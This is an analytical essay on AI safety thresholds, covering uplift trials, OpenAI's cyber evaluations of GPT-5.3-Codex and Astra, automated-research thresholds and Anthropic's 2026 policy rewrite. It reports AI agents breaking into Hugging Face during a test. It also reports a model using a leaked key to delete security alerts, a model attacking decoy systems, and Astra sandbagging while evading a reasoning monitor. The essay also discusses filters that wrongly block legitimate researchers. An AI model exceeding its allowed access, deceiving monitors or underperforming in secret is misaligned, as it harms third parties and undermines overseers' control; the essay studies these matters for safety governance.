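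Researchers would also have to decide how accurate a prediction needs to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a standard for a related problem, whether results on a harmless task predict results on a dangerous one. In their main text, they require the harmless task to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the dangerous task, but in their appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. The weak correlation between model accuracy and user improvement in the ChatBench study would meet only the weaker standard. A developer would need at least the stricter one, because a formula that leaves 94% of the variation unexplained could easily put a dangerous model on the wrong side of a threshold.

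Such a study would be expensive. Detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12% takes about 353 people per group, so testing five models against one control group would require more than 2,100. That is almost 14 times as many as in Active Site's trial, which makes the study unrealistic in a laboratory. Written tasks are more feasible because each person can answer many questions, but researchers would still need evidence that better written answers lead to better laboratory results.

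The relationship between benchmark scores and human uplift may also change as models improve. In Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview did almost as well as the model alone, so very little of its ability seems to have been lost. A formula based on the 2024 medical results, where most of the model's help didn't reach the user, could badly underestimate the uplift from a newer model that asked for missing details and explained which of its suggestions to trust.

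## What should trigger safeguards when the model acts without a human?

If a model can do the dangerous work itself, its developer should base the trigger on what the model completes alone, how reliably and at what cost. Human uplift is informative when the user's own skill still affects the result, as in a biology laboratory. But if the user only types in a goal and the model then breaks into a network, a novice and an expert would get much the same result, and the developer could learn nearly as much by running the model alone.

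Uplift measured per attempt can be negative even when a model increases total harm. Suppose a skilled criminal attacks ten companies a month by hand and breaks into one. With a model, the criminal can attack 1,000 a month but breaks into only 5% of them. The success rate falls by half, yet break-ins rise from one a month to 50. A trial could count total break-ins instead, but its result would mostly depend on how many copies of the model the participants could afford to run.

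A model can do harm that no user intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. No human attacker was involved, so no one could have measured uplift by comparing an attacker's abilities with and without the model.

### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

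OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks both describe what a model can automate. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real attacks.

There are also two ways to reach Critical. One is the ability to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The other is the ability to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

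Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold in cyber needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that nobody asked for, before large-scale use inside the company. This is in addition to the security and misuse safeguards that High also requires in biology. The High thresholds for biology and AI research don't list a misalignment requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". Setting the cyber threshold too high would also delay the misalignment safeguards.

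### The step to High

OpenAI's models improved quickly on hacking tests before any reached High. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI still placed the newer model below High but expected others to cross the threshold soon.

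OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks causing severe harm had all required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a benchmark and a passing score for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

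| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, the new model scored only three percentage points higher. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. The new model improved more on the simulated networks.

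Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, saw less of a change. In its tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking simulated networks (86% compared with 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% compared with 75%). It solved none of the long, multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, another of the company's tests. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the model "materially similar" to its predecessors and describes High as a conservative posture for deployment.

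Once GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three tests, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High. It did not claim to have proved that the model was High. OpenAI considers passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient", because even strong scores may not carry over to large attacks on hardened targets.

### What a simulated attack can show

A simulated network attack is a good candidate for a trigger because it is closer to a real attack than a list of separate hacking puzzles is. The model has to find its own route through a network and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated attack with 32 steps. The score on an attack this long depends heavily on how the evaluator counts success.

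Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The table shows four ways to look at the same model.

| Success on each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | Over 99% |

A model that is 95% reliable on each step gets less than halfway on average, but it would almost certainly finish at least once in ten tries. The trigger should use the last column if an attacker can fail without consequences, but the share of attempts that finish is more informative if one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

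OpenAI's Cyber Range uses the more permissive rule. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would pass more than half the time. Failing all 16 attempts is therefore useful evidence for ruling out the capability, but a pass doesn't show that the model can succeed reliably.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that its scenarios don't yet represent a hardened target, where monitoring and active defences could interrupt the attack. The simulated networks contain less clutter than a network that people use every day, which makes the best route easier to find. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, including the one in which it had to avoid triggering defences.

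In early attempts at that scenario, the model set off enough alerts to be locked out. It then found a key that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed. The first result still counts as evidence for triggering safeguards, because real networks also contain keys that someone forgot to remove, though it makes sense to discard it when comparing models on the same problem.

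### How Astra came to be Critical

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the threshold.

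GPT-6 Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first two tests in the table are Irregular's.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber, flaws in real software and hardware | Not reported | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
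| Sandbox Bench, escaping software restrictions | Not reported | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, working out how programs function without their source code | Not reported | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's classification | High | High | Critical |

OpenAI had already retired two of the tests it used for High because they had become too easy for models. One of the replacements, ExploitBench, was too easy from the start, as Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. Some of that score may reflect memory. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

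The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with some standard tools, and asked it to break into each. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

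These tests come much closer to the threshold than anything a developer can do in biology, because researchers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, then report the flaws to the maker. OpenAI still had to judge whether the threshold was met, because it refers to "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system may not count as many. Irregular found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra's help, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI has not named the products it tested, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected they were.

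The published evidence clearly shows that Astra can do part of what the threshold describes, but it is less clear that it can do so across "many" hardened systems and for flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI was right not to wait for proof of this, because each additional system would be another piece of critical software that the model could break into.

### Safeguards before the test

Testing a model that can act alone can itself cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, whereas a biology benchmark cannot cause an outbreak. If a developer adds safeguards only after a model has failed a test, the test itself runs without them.

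OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to test whether its models would attack decoy systems instead of doing the assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, never tried. Models can therefore become less inclined to do harm as they become more capable of it, and a trigger based on capability alone will not reflect that improvement.

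OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, on 7 August it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, but this was largely a response to the Hugging Face incident. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimates that such monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%.

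OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared that Astra had reached Critical. By then it had safeguards it considered sufficient, so the declaration halted nothing. An early warning should work this way, provided the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI judged them against a standard it had not published in advance. In April 2025, it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it declared Astra Critical under the old version.

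### Where people still matter in cyber

Measuring human uplift remains useful for models that cannot yet finish an attack alone. OpenAI notes that most research into software flaws with AI agents still involves a person, who chooses where to look, contributes ideas and stops the agent from wasting time. A skilled team using a model may therefore succeed where the model alone would fail. A trial would need to test professionals rather than novices to detect this.

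The attacker's skill also matters once safeguards are in place. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for Sol. But a skilled attacker may be better at splitting a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, spreading them over several accounts and combining the answers. A trial that gave one group the released model, with its safeguards, and another group ordinary tools would measure how much help still gets through.

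Such a trial would be easier to run than one in a laboratory, because computers can record every action and researchers can restore a practice network after each attempt. Researchers could also score speed and cost as well as success, which matters because OpenAI's threat model covers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attack requires. OpenAI did not report such a comparison between people for either GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra. Recruiting a control group could be difficult, as METR found when software developers became reluctant to work without AI.

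### Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could speed up the development of better models, so that new abilities in areas such as biology or cyber arrive faster than developers can test for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for automated AI research that would trigger at very different points.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
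|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, early indicator | A research agent with superhuman ability | Human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, late indicator | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
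| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Its own staff |
| Anthropic, second route | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help |

OpenAI's High threshold is a human uplift threshold, since it concerns how much more researchers achieve with the model. These researchers are all experts employed by OpenAI, so the company could give some teams the newest model and others an older one, then compare how much they get done.

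OpenAI instead tests models working alone. In February 2026, it used two benchmarks to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High capability threshold. One tested whether the model could reproduce changes to the company's own code, and the other whether it could explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI had dropped both by September, because models were nearing the top score on the first and the second turned out to include problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. These lower every model's score, so the February results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

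OpenAI used five newer tests for Astra. In one, the model had to find 41 real bugs in research experiments. The bugs had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, and Astra found 32 of them (78%). OpenAI placed Astra below High because it fell short of the score chosen in advance and left the harder bugs unsolved. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI points out that this doesn't show it could run training at the largest scale.

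An assistant that could fix three-quarters of such bugs would be valuable to most research teams. Whether it would have the impact of a capable engineer depends on how much time researchers spend debugging, how long they take to check the model's answers, and what they do with the time saved. The benchmarks measure none of these, so the published scores don't establish that Astra is below High, though it may well be.

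### From ninefold to 81-fold

Anthropic's second route depends on what it means to double progress. In its policy's example, developers triple their computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to having nine times the computing power with last year's methods.

Doubling the rate fits two ordinary years of growth into one. Each ordinary year multiplies the total by nine, so a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81, rather than by 18.

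This is a much higher bar than doubling what researchers get done. Suppose computing power still grows threefold, because AI researchers cannot build chip factories any faster. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling the pace of algorithmic research would supply only a ninefold gain, or 27-fold in total after including the growth in computing power.

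Even that assumes that researchers who are twice as productive make discoveries twice as fast. They may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, or may already have had the easiest ideas. If, for illustration, the pace of discovery rose with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Case | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total gain in a year | Rate of progress |
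|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, discoveries speed up 1.4 times | 3 | 4.7 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles, discoveries speed up twofold | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 3 | 27 | 81 | 2 |

Under the square-root assumption, researchers would have to become nine times as productive before Anthropic's threshold was met. Anthropic also notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. So even if staff correctly reported in a survey that they were working twice as fast, that would be poor evidence that the company had crossed the threshold. Their reports might also be wrong, since the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

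OpenAI's late indicator is even higher. If each model generation represents a fixed amount of progress, completing one in a fifth of the time means progressing five times as fast. Using Anthropic's example figures, a year at that pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. More staff, more computing power and general improvements in productivity don't count. The company wants to detect a feedback loop in which better models produce better models, and a one-time increase in hiring wouldn't create one.

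These causes are hard to separate because companies tend to increase all of them together. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold, for 81-fold progress overall. Half of the acceleration came directly from computing power. The other half came from better algorithms, but the company may also have hired more researchers and given them more computers for experiments. Automation could therefore account for anything from none of the acceleration to about half.

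Another difficulty is that spending more on chips could make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic requires progress to be double both the fastest rate it has seen without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models, and the rate it would otherwise expect. If the expected rate includes planned growth in computing power, buying more chips raises it. Suppose computing power grows ninefold a year and algorithms ordinarily add a threefold gain, making 27-fold in total. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, a 729-fold gain. If computing power still grew only ninefold, algorithms would have to improve four times as fast as usual.

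That correction helps isolate the effect of automation. But it also means a company could sustain very fast progress, with the risks of having too little time to test its models, and remain below the threshold because it had planned the spending. Whether safety work can keep up depends on the total rate of progress, whatever its cause.

But the threshold uses the word "plausible", so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that automation caused the doubling, and doubt about the cause should count towards crossing the threshold. A company could reduce this doubt by randomly choosing some projects to go without the newest model for a few weeks. It could then measure how much the model speeds up individual projects, but it would still have to estimate the effect on overall progress.

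Measuring progress is also difficult. Anthropic refers to the "aggregate capabilities" of AI, which a developer would normally estimate from many benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, they could hide an acceleration. Anthropic doesn't name the tests it will use and says it cannot yet give highly specific details.

### Is observed acceleration too late?

The advantage of waiting for an observed acceleration is that a model would find it harder to fake than a test score. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

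Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would underperform by choice. But a developer that relies only on test scores now has less reason to trust a low one. If research at the company is visibly speeding up, a low benchmark score doesn't change that.

The disadvantage is the delay, which was also Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's late indicator. Suppose the pace of progress at Anthropic doubles and the company needs six months of results to be confident of it. In those six months, it will have made a year's worth of ordinary progress. At the fivefold pace of OpenAI's indicator, three months would bring 15 months of ordinary progress. The models in use by then would be much more capable than those whose safeguards the company had last checked.

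Anthropic can act sooner because its threshold also covers a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. The first route also involves a forecast, since the company has to judge whether its models could replace its researchers. But full replacement is a late point at which to act. If a project has ten equal stages and models complete nine of them almost instantly, people still do the tenth, so the models have not replaced them, but the project takes about a tenth of the time.

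The safeguards also take time to prepare. When its models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete unusually ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for problems. A company could do little of this in the weeks after noticing that progress had doubled. Anthropic would also publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. It normally publishes risk reports every three to six months, but promises an additional analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

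Observed acceleration should therefore be a backstop, with earlier triggers for the safeguards that take longest to build. OpenAI's High threshold is one such trigger, but it requires only stronger security. It does not require the protections against misalignment that apply to models that reach High in cyber, even though a model that helps build its successors would have many opportunities to influence them. Anthropic has no earlier threshold for automated research, but accepts that it may be sensible to add one that is easier to measure and triggers milder versions of the same safeguards. One possible measure is the share of research tasks that models complete without help, checked against a sample of projects people do without the newest model.

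## What do developers do when the evidence is inconclusive?

Developers that could not tell whether a model had crossed a biological threshold have repeatedly switched on the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI cited similar uncertainty in 2026 when it first treated a model as High in cyber, and again when it warned that Astra might be Critical. In the two biological cases, the companies had safeguards they could afford to run. Anthropic had planned far more expensive safeguards for later models, but it dropped its fixed commitments to them in February 2026.

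### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to apply stronger safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive. When it released Opus 4, the company explained that a model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it had reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

Anthropic had made that determination for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model had improved on some tasks used as proxies for parts of weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory and expected to need several rounds of fixes. Without that preparation, Anthropic would have had to find temporary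 measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic found nothing in the tests of Opus 4 to change its mind. The model clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, so Anthropic could no longer rely on the earlier rule-out. Some outside testers reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic's planning trial was less decisive. The 2.5-fold gain in scores did not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic would have struggled to argue from it that the model was far below.

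When Anthropic explained the decision, it gave no scores and did not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. The precaution was not automatic, however, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved only modestly, at the same time with the ordinary protections.

At first, the classifiers screened only for biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

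### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry, although the company acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The table shows the main evidence the company did have.

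| Evidence | Result | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models, but all of them beat the human average of 40% | No rule-out, and no sign of an advance |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | Best of the models tested, but below the median of 19 scientists (42%) | Some support for a rule-out |
| Test of hands-on know-how | Below the experts' consensus (80%), but above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) | No rule-out |
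| World-Class Biology, ten selected questions | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 | The clearest measured advance |
| Ratings by seven experts | Average success of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried | An opinion about uplift |

OpenAI's list of biological and chemical evaluations does not include an uplift trial. The closest substitute was the opinion of the seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that rarely refused. They thought it could help people a great deal, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Because OpenAI's threshold is about novices, these opinions were a reason for concern but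 did not show that the model had crossed it.

The agent's advance on World-Class Biology was less impressive than it looks because SecureBio chose questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, so a model with better search had a good chance of scoring higher. On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. It scored below o3 on two other tests, but those scores could not support a rule-out either, because during that testing the agent had apparently begun to answer after a few seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches.

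OpenAI treated the model as High because it did not require proof of danger. A company that wanted to place the model below High could have cited the unchanged virology score, the scientists' lead on ProtocolQA and the serious mistakes. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that small gains add up. If each of five models is 10% better than the one before, the fifth is about 61% better than the model they started from, even though no single release seemed to justify acting.

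OpenAI ruled out High for the agent in cyber, where the evidence allowed it. The agent performed about as well as o3, and it could not complete a simulated attack on an online retailer unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. The following month, OpenAI gave almost the same explanation for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

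In *Risky Business*, NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended this approach to other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security that High requires, and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. This matters because a cautious classification protects people only if the safeguards it triggers are strong enough.

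### Who has to prove what

Failing to show that a model is dangerous does not show that it is safe. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has this effect, then runs a similar trial and finds no significant difference. Its estimate should fall only to about 14%, because the trial would miss an effect of this size nearly two times in three. For a finding of no significant difference to bring the estimate below 1%, the trial would need to detect the effect about 96% of the time.

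Whether 14% is low enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. A false alarm puts safeguards on a model that does not need them, at a cost of F. A miss leaves them off a model that does, at a cost of M, which is the harm that the safeguards could have been expected to prevent. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, switching on the safeguards is the better choice on average when:

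p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p, the probability of danger, is above 50%, but if a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act when p is above 1%. A developer that waits until it is 95% sure of the danger is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons, the mistake could contribute to thousands of deaths, whereas the developer can later remove a filter that proves unnecessary. This is a good reason to make the developer show that its model is below the threshold. But no test can reduce the probability that the model is above the threshold to zero, so the developer still has to decide how small that probability must be for it to go without the safeguards.

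The formula also shows that developers have a conflict of interest, because they bear much of F, through lost sales, extra computing and delay, while the public bears most of M. A developer that considered only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence of danger than the public would want.

### The people whom safeguards block

One drawback of a false alarm is that it hinders legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers will sometimes block harmless work. It reported that it had greatly reduced such errors before release and expected the remaining errors to affect only a small part of its traffic.

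If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block many more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose ten in every million conversations about biology are dangerous. A filter that blocks all ten, along with one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, will block about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the conversations it blocks will be harmless.

Most of those users lose only a little time, but someone who studies dangerous viruses for a living may run into the filter every day. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected people with laboratory training to benefit most from it. Safeguards meant to stop novices may therefore hinder trained researchers the most.

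Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of the filtering. To qualify, an organisation needs an established relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following its rules, and Anthropic must have verified that it is legitimate. A large drug company could probably meet these conditions easily, but a student or a new laboratory might not, even if their work were just as valuable.

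These drawbacks are a reason to keep the safeguards narrow and remove any that prove unnecessary, but a developer can remove them only after finding that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might lift the protections. Nine months later it still considered the evidence on biological risk ambiguous, and it made the temporary precaution permanent by promising to maintain or improve the protections.

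### When a rule-out became a matter of opinion

Anthropic continued to conclude that its models had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but with less and less confidence. The threshold at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

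If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. It did part of this anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because Anthropic could tell with some confidence whether a new model was better than Opus 4.5, even when it could not tell whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

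In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 protections, but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for a later model. He also noted that the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days to test an early version, which he considered enough time only for limited automated tests.

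Two weeks after its admission, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with its current, much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It therefore no longer had to make the judgement it had found so difficult.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The new threshold was part of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had already stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. In 2026, it also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, an approach it now called "overly rigid". It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Developers can choose the evidence and safeguards that support their argument.

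Anthropic said its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

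This uncertainty weakened one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that it could not make a strong public case when the model only might have crossed one. It also cited slow government action and a political climate opposed to regulation as obstacles.

Anthropic's other reason was the cost of the safeguards at higher levels, some of which it thought no company could build alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible". Under the old rule, Anthropic might have had to pause because it could not rule out a danger that nobody had demonstrated, which would have made F in the formula enormous. Anthropic also argued that M would be smaller than it seemed, because competitors with weaker protections would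 continue and set the pace of development. That argument supports a common rule better than it supports any one company's decision to proceed, since the company's competitors could make the same argument.

### A strong argument, but who judges it?

Responses to the rewrite differed mainly over whether a fixed commitment would have held. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the change at first but became more positive. They point out that the old commitment to pause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They had also thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about such limits to a promise it would not keep.

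Williams and Freund also describe how Anthropic's old policy could distort the evidence. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason not to declare it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit in its risk reports that a risk is high without having to pause.

Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, and it must seek independent review only in narrow circumstances.

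Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is much more critical. He saw the old safety levels as a way for Anthropic to bind itself in advance. If a safeguard later proved expensive, the company would have to pay for it or admit it had broken its word. He expects that a company can always find an argument to convince itself if a release matters enough. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes of Anthropic. He recognises that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it, but thinks rules must be more concrete until someone trustworthy can judge the arguments.

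A rule that can stop a release discourages honest findings, but without one the company can report a danger and release the model anyway. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, considers it an advantage that the risk reports cannot block a release, because this makes them more likely to be candid.

The record does not show that companies always choose the cheaper interpretation. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the costlier classification in 2025, when they could have defended the cheaper one. But Anthropic has also loosened some of its rules when they became difficult to meet:

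- In 2024, it finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushed testing gave poorer results.
- On 14 May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control.
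- In February 2026, it replaced the AI research threshold that it was struggling to rule out.

Anthropic disclosed all three changes, and each may have been reasonable. The rewrite also added duties, including a threshold for sabotage. But a company under competitive pressure will more easily see faults in a rule when that rule is about to delay a release, and outsiders can't tell from the company's explanation whether it noticed the faults before it wanted to avoid the delay.

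Independent reviewers could reduce this problem because a delayed release does not hurt them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers still cannot require a safeguard. Under a stronger rule, developers could change their tests as often as they need to, but would have to keep the safeguards on until a reviewer with no stake in the release accepted the argument for removing them.

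## Can measured uplift replace benchmark scores as the trigger?

Measured uplift can't replace benchmark scores as the trigger for switching safeguards on, because trials take too long and a developer needs other evidence to decide when to run one. Uplift is better suited to deciding whether safeguards can be removed. In biology, where the leading models already pass most quick tests, a large trial is one of the few ways a developer could show that its model adds little risk.

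### The case for replacing scores

Most thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe help a model gives a person. A trial measures this help on people, while a developer using a benchmark has to infer it from what the model does alone. In Amazon's trial, expert-level instruction was so common that Gupta and colleagues called it "a baseline capability, not a differentiator", but material uplift appeared only for radiological weapons. Biology showed the least uplift, so a developer using it as a stand-in for the other domains would have missed the radiological result.

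A trial also includes the user, who may waste a model's help or add to it. To tell these apart, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone and calculating two ratios:

- **Uplift ratio:** the result of people with the model, divided by the result of people alone.
- **Synergy ratio:** the result of people with the model, divided by the result of people alone or of the model alone, whichever is higher.

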